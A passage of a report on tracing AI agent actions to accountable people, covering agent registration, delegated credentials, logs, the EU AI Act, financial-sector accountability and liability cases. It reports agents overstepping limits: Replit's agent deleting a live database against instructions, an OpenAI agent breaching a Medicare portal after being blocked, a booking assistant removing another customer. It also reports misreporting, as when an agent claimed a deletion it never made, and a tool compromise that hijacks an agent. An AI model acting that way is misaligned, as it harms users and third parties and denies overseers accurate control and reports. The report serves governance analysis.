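| Someone registers the agent | Its purpose, version, permissions and accountable owner | The owner leaves, or a team skips registration |
| The agent gets a credential | Which agent holds it and when it expires | Two agents share a key |
| A person grants authority | Who granted it, for what task, up to what limit and until when | The agent uses the person's own login |
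| The agent passes on part of the authority | Each grant in order, back to the person | The record shows only the last agent |
| The sub-agent acts | The request, the source of the bank details, any approval and the result | A tool logs in with an account that many agents share |
| Someone audits the payment | One job number on every entry | An agent can edit the log, or nobody can match the entries |

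### Registering the agent

IMDA recommends that one central system issue and track all agent identities and their permissions, so that a company can spot anomalies and remove agents it no longer needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also want companies to regularly compare their registry of agents with the agents that are running, and to deny access to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. Denying access is the more useful measure, because an agent won't work if its team skips registration.

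IMDA would tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. The resulting chain could still end without a named person. If the execution agent's entry lists only the planning agent, and the planning agent's entry lists only "Operations", an investigator can trace an action only to a department of perhaps 60 people. The company should require every such chain to end with a person's name.

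A company can work out what share of its agents have a named owner, although neither IMDA nor the agencies estimate how many organisations can list their agents and owners. Suppose its login records show 120 agents active last month. Its registry lists 90 of them, and 75 of those have an owner who still works there and has accepted the role. The company can name an owner for 62.5% of its agents. The true share may be lower, because an agent that uses an employee's login would not show up as an agent.

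Some products now require a name, or something close to it, when an agent is registered. In Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's product for managing agent identities, every new agent identity must have a "sponsor", who is accountable for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether to keep it. An agent can also have an "owner", Microsoft's term for the technical administrator who manages its settings and credentials, but this role is optional. The sponsor is therefore closer to what earlier sections called the accountable owner.

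Microsoft's *Assign Sponsors and Owners to Agent Identities* describes the sponsor as "a human user", but the product's documentation also allows a group, whose members all get the sponsor's powers. An agent can have up to 100 sponsors, including at most five groups. A company could therefore meet the requirement by entering its whole finance department and still not know which person is accountable for the agent.

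The default choice of sponsor is also questionable. A user who creates an agent through an application without choosing a sponsor normally becomes the sponsor. So a developer who sets up an agent for an afternoon's trial could still be accountable for it a year later, without having agreed to that.

Sponsors can disable or delete an agent but can't change its settings or switch it back on, according to Entra Diff's *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. This is sensible because the accountable person can stop the agent alone but needs somebody else to restart it. If the head of accounts payable were the sponsor, though, she would need a technical colleague to change the agent's configuration.

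When a sponsor changes jobs or leaves, a company can use a Microsoft workflow to transfer the role to the sponsor's manager. The agent then always has a sponsor, but the manager may know nothing about the agent. A preview feature warns owners when an agent has been inactive for 60 days and disables the agent after 90, according to Entra Diff. It would not catch a forgotten agent that still pays invoices every day.

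### Credentials and authority

An agent proves its identity with a credential, such as a secret key or a certificate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say each agent should have its own. A shared key would hide which agent acted. A stolen key can be used until somebody changes it, so the agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is finished.

A credential shows which agent acted but not who authorised it. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body, distinguishes impersonation from delegation. In impersonation, the agent acts as though it were the user, for example by using their login. If the finance director gives the planning agent her password and it pays $8,000 at three in the morning, the bank's records show that she made the payment. If she says the agent did it, nobody can check, so she could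 also blame the agent for a payment she made herself.

With delegation, the agent presents a token (a digital pass) that names both the person who granted the authority and the agent using it, so the payment software can record both. IMDA also recommends recording the capacity in which an agent acts, since the same agent might help a clerk during the day and run scheduled jobs at night.

As a rule of thumb, IMDA says people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. A clerk who may approve payments up to $5,000 could not authorise an agent to pay Harlow's $8,000. But if the finance director gave the execution agent a $50,000 limit and any employee can send it requests, the clerk might get the payment made by asking that agent. Security specialists call this a "confused deputy", a trusted agent that someone uses to do what they couldn't do directly. To prevent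 it, the software has to check both the requester's limit and the agent's and apply the lower one, here $5,000. Larger requests would go to someone with a higher limit.

Authority should also expire. IMDA recommends limiting it to a period or a session, but South points out that time limits don't suit agents that work very fast. An execution agent that normally pays 40 invoices an hour might pay 4,000 if it malfunctioned. A credential that allows 40 payments of at most $10,000 each would cap the loss at $400,000, however fast the agent worked.

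A payment outside the grant needs a new decision. An existing OpenID standard lets an agent send an approval request to a person's phone and continue other work while it waits. The request can describe the payment, and the answer becomes part of the audit trail, so the record shows who made the exception as well as who set the original limit.

### A payroll agent authorised each month

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company that sells secure data processing, grants authority to its own payroll agent one month at a time. According to its case study for IMDA, the human resources director issues a signed digital credential before each monthly run. The credential specifies:

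- which employees' records the agent can use
- the rates for contributions required by the government
- the categories and limits for expense claims
- the most the agent can transfer to the bank, set at total base salary plus a margin

A protected part of the computer hardware holds salaries and bank details and does the sensitive calculations. The agent receives only reference numbers and general reasons for any problem. The same hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks any action the credential doesn't allow. Every step, including blocked actions, goes into a log designed to be tamper-proof.

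Having the director authorize each monthly payment run and set its limits is a good way to link payments to a person. She makes 12 decisions a year instead of approving hundreds of payments, so she has a better chance of thinking about each one. Because authority lasts for one run, a new director has to grant it again instead of inheriting an old permission that nobody remembers. A director could still copy last month's limits without reading them, and the log would look the same as if she had read them.

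The limits can't catch every mistake either. If base salaries total $500,000 and the margin is 5%, the agent can transfer up to $525,000. An error that overpaid one employee by $20,000 would stay within that limit and go through unless another check caught it. Terminal 3 has a commercial interest in this kind of technology, and its description of its own system gives no figures for errors or blocked actions.

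Google's Agent Payments Protocol also uses signed records, one for the user's instruction and another for the specific purchase. But if the user has authorised a purchase in advance, the agent can generate the second record itself when the conditions are met. South presents these records as proof of what the user authorised, but they don't always show that the user saw the purchase.

### Passing authority to another agent

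IMDA says authority should generally be non-transferable, but an agent that calls another agent to make a payment has to pass some authority on. The recorded grants and expiry times that the cyber security agencies recommend are important in such cases. The permission should also get narrower each time an agent passes it on.

For example, the finance director might authorise the planning agent to spend up to $200,000 on approved invoices this week. The planning agent could then let the execution agent pay $8,000 to one account, for Harlow's invoice only, within the next ten minutes. The retrieval agent would get permission to read only Harlow's record. The payment software should check every grant in the chain back to the finance director. If it checks only the last one, it can confirm that the planning agent approved the payment, but not that anybody had authorised the planning agent.

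South describes two ways to narrow a permission. In the first, the planning agent requests a more limited token from a central server. This causes a short delay, but the company can enforce its rules in one place and cancel access more easily. In the second, the planning agent makes the limited token itself, without contacting a server. This suits networks of agents that don't share a server, but if the finance director withdraws the planning agent's authority at 10:00, the tokens it passed on at 9:55 may still work. A company paying suppliers can probably tolerate the central server's delay, so the first method is the better choice.

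An agent still has an identity after the company cancels its current access. South warns that a compromised agent may keep its registration and trusted relationships with other systems, and so remain a threat. To retire an agent completely, the company has to delete its identity, remove it from every list of permitted users, and transfer or close anything it owned. The company should keep the old logs, or it won't be able to explain the agent's earlier payments.

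### When a trusted agent has been misused

A log can mislead an investigator even when the agent's identity and permissions are valid. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and communicate with vendors. To avoid delays, the organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents gradually start to rely on the procurement agent's output and trust its actions.

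In the case mentioned earlier, an attacker compromises a minor tool and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Nothing sets off an alert, and the logs show only a trusted agent acting under its own identity, so the attack takes longer to detect.

Each log entry may be accurate, since the procurement agent did approve the payment and had permission to do so. But the entry would look the same if a manager had requested the payment or the agent had made an honest mistake. An investigator could use the registry to find the agent's owner, who must explain the payment, but not to find the person who caused it.

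The investigator also needs to know what prompted the action. If the log links every payment to a purchase request and an invoice, a payment with neither will stand out. The log should record what each tool returned to the agent before the agent acted, because the compromised tool's output might otherwise leave no trace. The agencies recommend using several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs, and rechecking an agent's authority at every request. Rechecking alone would not have stopped these payments, because the agent had permission to make them. The organisation would also have had to narrow that permission.

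A complete delegation chain can still lead to the wrong person. If somebody changes the bank details while a genuine invoice is being processed, the chain leads back to the finance director, who authorised the week's payments but knew nothing about the change. Investigators should interview the person named at the end of the chain first, without assuming that person is responsible.

### What logs can't show

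The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend keeping agents in isolated environments with no write access to logs, and IMDA says nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. Separate software therefore has to record what agents do, for example a gateway that every request passes through. Otherwise the log is only the agent's own account, which can be wrong. In the two-week laboratory test, the agent Ash reported deleting a secret that was still there.

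A log that is protected from changes can still lack the information needed to judge a decision. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* separates evidence that an organisation followed its process from evidence that lets someone judge whether the process was adequate. In one of its examples, a fraud detection system gives a transaction a risk score of 0.72. The threshold for review is 0.75, so the transaction goes through and later turns out to be fraudulent. The log can show that the system followed the rule, but an investigator also needs to know why 0.75 was the right threshold for that type of transaction.

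For Harlow's payment, an entry that reads "account valid, amount within limit" has the same weakness. It shows that the checks happened but not why the retrieval agent chose that account. The paper lists six kinds of information that a decision record should contain and concludes that agent systems can't fully supply any of them. This conclusion rests on a conceptual argument and the author's own criteria, not on tests of real systems. A fixed sequence of payment agents could probably meet those criteria better than an open-ended swarm.

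A large volume of logs is more of a problem for finding unknown mistakes than for investigating a known one. If each payment produces 30 entries, 40 payments an hour produce 9,600 entries in an eight-hour day, and nobody will read them all. But if every entry has a job number, someone investigating Harlow's payment can pull up the 30 entries for it. IMDA suggests giving priority to high-risk activities, such as payments and changes to databases. If a company keeps full records for only a sample of payments to save money, it may not have a full record of Harlow's.

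Detailed logs can also invade people's privacy. South warns that the records auditors need could be used to build profiles of the people agents act for. The log of a human resources agent, for instance, might show which employees asked about sick leave. Some cryptographic methods let an agent prove it has permission without revealing its identity, but they are hard to combine with existing standards. They would also weaken accountability unless an investigator could recover the identity when something went wrong.

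If logs can't be deleted, the company can't remove personal data that should never have been in them. To avoid this, the company can record a reference number in the log and keep the bank details in a separate system with tighter access. An auditor would need permission to look up the details.

Many logs also contain the model's written reasoning. Google and several Singapore government agencies tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. In many cases the agent included personal details that the application didn't need. Reviewers read its reasoning and found that the agent sometimes considered the details relevant, or assumed it had to include everything it had received. According to IMDA, such findings could help developers write more specific instructions.

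But the reasoning an agent writes down may not reflect what drove its choice, so an investigator should treat it as a lead to test. If the retrieval agent writes that it chose an account because it was the most recent, the company could change the dates in a copy of the database and see whether the agent's choice changes. If it doesn't, the date probably wasn't the reason.

### Available, draft and unsolved

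Much of what a company needs to trace actions within its own systems already exists. Tracing gets harder when an agent connects to other services, serves several people or works across organisations. The table reflects South's October 2025 paper, except for the Microsoft and NIST entries, which are more recent.

| Part of the chain | Status | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| A sponsor for each agent, in Microsoft Entra Agent ID | Available, with some related features in preview | The sponsor can be a group |
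| Narrower tokens for sub-agents, through OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange | Published standard | Agents must be able to reach a central server |
| Secure connections between agents and tools, through the Model Context Protocol | In use | The protocol doesn't standardise the tool server's next login |
| Adding and removing agents the way companies manage employees' accounts | Draft extension to an existing standard | Vendors have no final version to follow |
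| Carrying a user's and an agent's identity into another organisation's systems | Draft | Both organisations have to support it |
| US work on agent identity, at NIST | Draft concept paper | NIST has only proposed a project |
| One agent serving several users | Unsolved | No popular protocol supports it |
| Long delegation chains across organisations | Unsolved | Nobody can reliably cancel every grant at once |

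The Model Context Protocol originally had no way to authenticate anyone. Its developers later adopted OAuth 2.1, a framework that lets software act for a user without having the user's password. As of October 2025, the protocol standardised this for the connection between an agent's software and the server that provides a tool, but not for how that server logs in to the service behind it, such as Salesforce, so developers often built their own method. If the server uses one shared account, Salesforce's log shows the same name for every agent and employee using that server.

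South also criticises the protocol's original registration method, which let any software obtain credentials without a link to a developer or organisation, so an agent could have a unique identity that could not be traced to anyone. Under a proposed replacement, the software would publish its details at a web address that the server can check. According to IMDA, a company could also use the protocol as a control, by logging every exchange and allowing only trusted servers.

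The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still at an early stage in its work on agent identity. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), which NIST (2026) describes as input for a "potential" project on applying identity standards to agents. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper received over 600 formal responses. NIST has since released a summary of the comments, but its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* project page still lists the work as "Soliciting Comments".

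In its reply to NIST, the OpenID Foundation (2026) described a gap between what people expect of agents and what developers have implemented. A NIST post based on the public comments adds that identity systems have had many of the problems for decades. Companies can therefore stop sharing keys between agents without waiting for a new standard.

Agents that serve several people are a newer problem. South imagines a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent has her access to salary data, so it may reveal salaries to colleagues who aren't allowed to see them. The safest rule is to let the agent use only information that everyone in the channel may see, but one new member with little access could then make it nearly useless. In a test for the property company City Developments Limited, the consultancy Knovel logged in to seven accounts with different permissions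 and used indirect questions to look for leaks. This is a sensible way to test an agent that talks to each user separately, but it wouldn't show what happens when users share a conversation.

Linking an action to a person is harder when an agent works across organisations. South's example is a financial adviser's agent that collects data from a bank, an investment platform and a credit agency. No single identity system covers all three, so each has to decide whether to trust evidence that the customer authorised the agent elsewhere. The payment company has a simpler version of this problem with its retrieval agent. If the vendor's agent starts sub-agents on the vendor's systems, the company's records may end with the request it sent to the vendor.

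Agents that operate a web browser bypass most of these controls. They click the same buttons as a person, often under that person's login, so the website can hardly tell them apart. A proposed standard called Web Bot Auth would let an agent's platform identify itself to the website, but it would not show what the user had authorised the agent to do. A company that has to trace every payment to a named person should therefore make payments through a system that checks and records delegated authority, even if a browser agent would be quicker to set up.

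## Who answers in law, and who answered in recent cases

Even a complete record of a payment is of little use unless somebody can demand to see it and act on what it shows. Inside a company, the audit committee can do both. Regulators, courts and parliaments can too, but only where the law gives them the power.

### Guidance and legal duties

Voluntary guidance such as IMDA's framework and the World Economic Forum's playbook gives nobody that power, but it may still matter in a dispute. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks*, some AI laws protect companies that follow recognised good practice. A contract can also make guidance binding. If Harlow's customer promises its bank that it will follow IMDA's framework, the bank can sue if the customer doesn't.

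Guidance does very little for people affected by someone else's AI agent. In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked classes at an Australian gym earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's approval, and it couldn't undo the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by repeating its advice on low-risk tasks and human approval. That advice may help the next user, but the customer who lost the place can't enforce it. They would need a legal claim against the user, the gym or the assistant's supplier, which is hardly worthwhile over a gym class.

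### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally count, but the agent that pays Harlow's invoices and the retailer's refund agent probably wouldn't. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

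The Act divides oversight between the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, and the deployer. For example, a vendor might sell a hospital an agent that ranks applicants for nursing jobs, and a recruiter at the hospital would oversee it.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the vendor to design the agent so that people can oversee it effectively, with measures that suit its risks, autonomy and context. The recruiter must be able to understand what the agent can and can't do, interpret its rankings, disregard them and stop the agent safely. The vendor must also enable her to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the agent's output, which Article 14 calls automation bias.

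The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and monitor the agent according to the vendor's instructions. If it has reason to think the agent poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the agent and tell the vendor and the regulator without undue delay. After a serious incident, it must inform the vendor immediately and then the authorities. It must also keep the agent's logs for at least six months if it controls them, so a hospital whose vendor holds the logs could comply with Article 26 and still be unable to explain a ranking.

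"Authority" is probably the most useful word in that list, because it rules out assigning oversight to a recruiter who can see a bad ranking but has to accept it. Article 26 still doesn't require the hospital to name an accountable owner for the agent. The hospital could appoint twelve competent recruiters to oversee the agent without deciding which manager explains why it kept rejecting older nurses.

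Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a system out of the high-risk category either. In draft guidelines, the Commission says human involvement "has no effect" on the classification, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). A deployer can also take on a provider's duties. If the hospital used a general-purpose tool to build its own agent for sifting CVs, it would have to meet Article 14 as well as Article 26.

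For systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. Separate confirmation may work better than the two-person crews in Skitka and colleagues' flight experiments, if neither person knows what the other decided.

### When the duties start

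The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most systems, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act, came into force on 27 July, the National Law Review reports. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists their start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as the hospital's agent, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment left the first two paragraphs of Article 26 unchanged, including the one on competence and authority, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*.

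The AI Act's AI literacy duty already requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, and enforcement started in August 2026 (Data Protection Report, *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now*, 2026). So the hospital has to help its recruiter learn about the agent now, but the Act won't require it to give her authority over the agent until December 2027.

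Data protection law covers part of this gap. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still make an automated decision under the GDPR. If the recruiter always follows the agent's ranking, the hospital might still be making an automated decision, even though she can reject the ranking.

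### Who has to counter automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier, two legal scholars, criticise the AI Act's treatment of automation bias. Article 14 mentions the bias only among the provider's duties, but the bias affects people who work for the deployer, and the deployer controls several of its causes, including workload, training and the working environment. The nursing agent's vendor can improve the screen and write a clear warning, but it can't stop the hospital from giving the recruiter 300 rankings to check in one morning.

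Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts should read the two articles together, so that "competence, training and support" includes helping overseers to resist the bias. This reading is reasonable, but they call it only plausible, and a deployer could point out that the legislators mentioned automation bias elsewhere and left it out of Article 26.

Laux and Ruschemeier also question what the duty to "remain aware" of automation bias demands. A vendor might satisfy those words with a notice saying that people tend to trust computers too much, but this probably wouldn't achieve much, since even training only partly reduced the bias in the flight experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider should have to check whether its measures work.

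Proving a breach would be difficult. Suppose the recruiter rejects a qualified nurse whom the agent ranked last. She may have over-trusted the agent, or she may have read the application and judged it weak herself. It is rarely possible to tell which from a single decision, and rerunning her work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could examine her working conditions and the times of her decisions. If she confirmed 60 rankings in four minutes, that would suggest over-trust, but a plausible time for each decision would prove much less.

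A court would also need to know what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example in which a provider treats a hiring process as fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Ten men and ten women apply, and the company invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the process fails the test, although inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. The overseer might decide that the process was fair anyway, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind her to the provider's 80% rule. If people can't agree whether the output was wrong, it is hard to show that she accepted it out of automation bias.

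The duty could also lead overseers to trust a system too little. A provider worried about liability might design its screen to make them doubt every output, and they would then reject more correct ones. This would harm the deployer and the people wrongly turned down. Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, so it has no matching rule about excessive distrust.

Laux and Ruschemeier think an amendment unlikely and suggest using technical standards instead. The standards could require providers, and ideally deployers, to follow current research on how people work with AI. They might include a checklist of known causes of automation bias and their remedies, which would be cheaper than testing every system for it. The postponement gives the standards bodies more time to write such standards. But a checklist would be a poor substitute for seeded tests when an agent asks for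 hundreds of approvals a day.

### Named people in financial services

Financial regulators have required firms to assign responsibility to particular people since long before AI agents existed. The AI Act relies partly on their rules, so a bank that follows EU financial rules on internal governance automatically meets the Act's basic monitoring duty.

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime began with banks in 2016 and later spread to most financial firms. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. Under section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can penalise a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the part of the business where the breach happened, and that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position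 could reasonably have taken to prevent it. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises banks and insurers, has an equivalent power.

This comes close to the accountable owner described earlier, since it has a forum and real consequences. It also separates having to answer from being to blame, because a manager who took reasonable steps has a defence even when the firm doesn't.

A case about ordinary software shows how the regime applies to someone who relied on a supplier. In 2018, the bank TSB moved its customers' data to a new system, and many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for weeks. A company in the same banking group had built the system and used many subcontractors. In 2023, the PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. His job included supervising the supplier, and the PRA found that he had not taken reasonable steps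 to make sure that TSB managed it properly, including by testing the supplier's assurances that it was ready.

It is less clear how much checking of an AI agent counts as "reasonable steps". A head of payments who never tested her AI agents would probably fail that standard. If she tested them every month and the vendor changed the model overnight, she would have a better defence. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on what assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

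In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) oversees brokerage firms. Its Rule 3110 requires each firm to supervise its staff through a system "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities laws. The firm must designate qualified people to supervise each line of business, but it keeps final responsibility. An AI agent isn't a member of staff, so the rule applies to it mainly through the people who use it and the supervisors who are meant to check their work.

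In its 2026 annual oversight report, FINRA warns that AI agents may act without human approval, exceed the authority a user meant to give them, and take so many steps that firms can't explain the result. It suggests that firms consider where to keep a human in the loop, how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. The report creates no new duties, but a firm that knew of these risks and did nothing about them would find it harder to argue that its supervision was reasonably designed.

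Singapore relies more on guidelines. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has told financial institutions since 2021 to identify the senior managers responsible for their core functions. In November 2025, it consulted on guidelines for managing AI risk, which also cover agents. In the draft, MAS makes boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI. It also asks firms to keep an inventory of their AI and to judge each use by its potential impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it.

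| Source | Who has to answer | What can follow a failure | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK duty of responsibility | The senior manager for that part of the business | A fine or a ban for that person | Binding |
| FINRA Rule 3110 | The firm and its designated supervisors | Disciplinary action | Binding on member firms |
| FINRA's 2026 report | Nobody new | Evidence of what firms should have known | Observations |
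| MAS's guidelines on individual accountability | Named senior managers | A worse assessment of the firm by MAS | Guidelines |
| MAS's AI proposals of November 2025 | Board and senior management | A worse assessment of the firm by MAS | Consultation draft |

A bank in Singapore has more reason to follow guidelines than the last column might suggest, because MAS also supervises it and decides on its licence. A retailer that ignores IMDA's framework has no such supervisor.

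### Blaming the software or its vendor

Most companies that use agents are outside banking, and their legal duties come from ordinary contract, negligence and discrimination law. In February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which concerned a chatbot that gave a customer wrong information.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a customer could apply for the lower fare within 90 days after the ticket was issued. The airline's policy, on another page of the same site, did not allow claims after the trip. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for the difference, but Air Canada refused.

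Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one page against another. The tribunal awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

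The decision is good evidence that "the software did it" is a weak defence, but its scope is narrow. It came from a small claims tribunal, and other courts don't have to follow it. The chatbot only gave information and took no actions. The tribunal didn't consider whether a vendor should reimburse the airline, or who at Air Canada should have checked the answers. Moffatt's claim didn't depend on either question, so a company's liability can be simple to establish even when it is hard to work out who inside the company was accountable.

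*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, concerns whether the vendor can be liable too. Derek Mobley says more than 100 employers turned him down after he applied through Workday's hiring platform. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

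Workday argued that it only supplied the software and that its customers made the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was the employers' "agent", in the older legal sense of someone who acts for another. Under that theory, a company could be liable under discrimination law if employers had handed it part of their traditional job of rejecting applicants. She saw no good reason to treat a software decision-maker differently from a human one. She dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency.

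In May 2025, the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective claim for age discrimination. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's tools discriminated, and Workday denies that they did. The rulings also don't protect employers, who can still be liable for their own hiring. They suggest that a vendor can't always defend itself by arguing that its customer made the decision, particularly if its product rejects applicants for the customer.

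*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) makes a theoretical case for placing more of the responsibility on the deployer. It starts from the premise that nobody can make promises on another party's behalf. Whoever receives an output can refuse it, so responsibility passes to the recipient. The model produces text, and the software around it determines whether that text leads to action. Burgess therefore concludes that the agent's owner has the ultimate responsibility for what it does.

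Burgess's argument fits *Moffatt* well, since Air Canada chose to put the chatbot in front of customers. It fits *Mobley* badly, and it assumes that the downstream party has a real choice. An employer that receives only a shortlist can't reconsider an applicant it never sees. Burgess accepts that another party's negligence could shift the balance of blame, and that complicated systems may have no single culprit. The argument is most persuasive on the buyer's power to refuse. The more a buyer can inspect and reject, the fairer it is to hold the buyer responsible.

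### Replit's deleted database

Recent incidents show who answers in practice, often without a court or regulator. They are not a representative sample, because they became public after a customer complained, a company searched its records or a journalist heard about them. Incidents that a deployer fixed quietly, for example by restoring a backup, are missing. A few cases can show that a particular arrangement can fail and how people responded. They can't show how often it fails or whether a named owner would have helped, because nobody has compared them with similar deployments that had one.

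In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells coding tools. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had told it to make no further changes without his permission. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he found that he could.

Lemkin was the user, the deployer, the injured party and the person meant to be watching the agent. He discovered the loss himself, soon after it happened, by looking at his application and questioning the agent. But his instruction to the agent was only text in a conversation. Replit had allowed the agent to change live data while it was still developing the application, and Lemkin may not have known this was possible.

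He described the incident on X, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied within days. Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered a refund and promised to investigate. Replit said it would separate development databases from live ones, make backups easier to restore and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Separating the databases is the most important change, because it limits what the agent can do rather than giving it another instruction.

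Lemkin got an answer quickly, but he had a large audience and Replit had a reputation to protect. A less prominent customer with the same complaint might have received only a reply from the support desk. No outside body checked Replit's account of what happened or could require the changes.

### OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal

In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending in Australia. It failed to get non-public data from one government institute, then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, where it read public and non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, and ministers described the impact as minor.

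Documents that the government tabled in parliament in November give the dates, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tip-offs | 83 |
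| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

Nobody seems to have been watching the agent closely enough in June to stop it. OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed old test and training runs, after its agents attacked the technology company Hugging Face in July. The Australian government was responsible for protecting the portal, but it didn't notice the breach either. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered without the company's email.

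OpenAI then took 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts first. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*, he also said staff saw the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Services Australia responded similarly. It rated the incident "low" in impact, and its security staff concentrated on confirming and fixing the weakness. When a ministerial adviser asked about the incident nine days after the email, they had not told Australia's AI Safety Institute.

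The tabled documents also suggest that the injured party had reasons to keep quiet. A minister's staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first. The head of information security at Services Australia wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything without the other's consent. There can be good reasons for such an agreement, such as allowing time to finish repairs, but the public may never hear of a breach if the organisations that caused and suffered it agree to stay silent.

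Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in late September. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes him as saying that the agent had met blocks and "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". Kwon flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October and apologised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

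The hearing had most of what Bovens requires for accountability. Kwon explained the company's conduct and took questions, and the committee's chair called the incident "utterly unacceptable". Kwon probably wasn't supervising agents in June, but he could still answer for the company. The consequences were weaker. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told the inquiry they had not started an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The article also describes the breach as one in which OpenAI was found to have broken no law, but the police's explanation is not such a finding.

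OpenAI says it now monitors models in real time during tests and sets off an alarm if one uses the internet in an unintended way. It also promises to notify affected organisations before it has all the facts, and it told the state of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. In October the company was still searching its old records, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and had notified over 100 organisations worldwide. Most of the incidents behind those notifications have received far less public attention than the Medicare one, which is another reason not to generalise from it.

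The Australian minister responsible asked for the data to be moved from the old portal to a better-protected government site. This was sensible whoever was to blame, because another company's agent or a criminal could have found the same weakness.

### Tests by Google, Meta and Irregular

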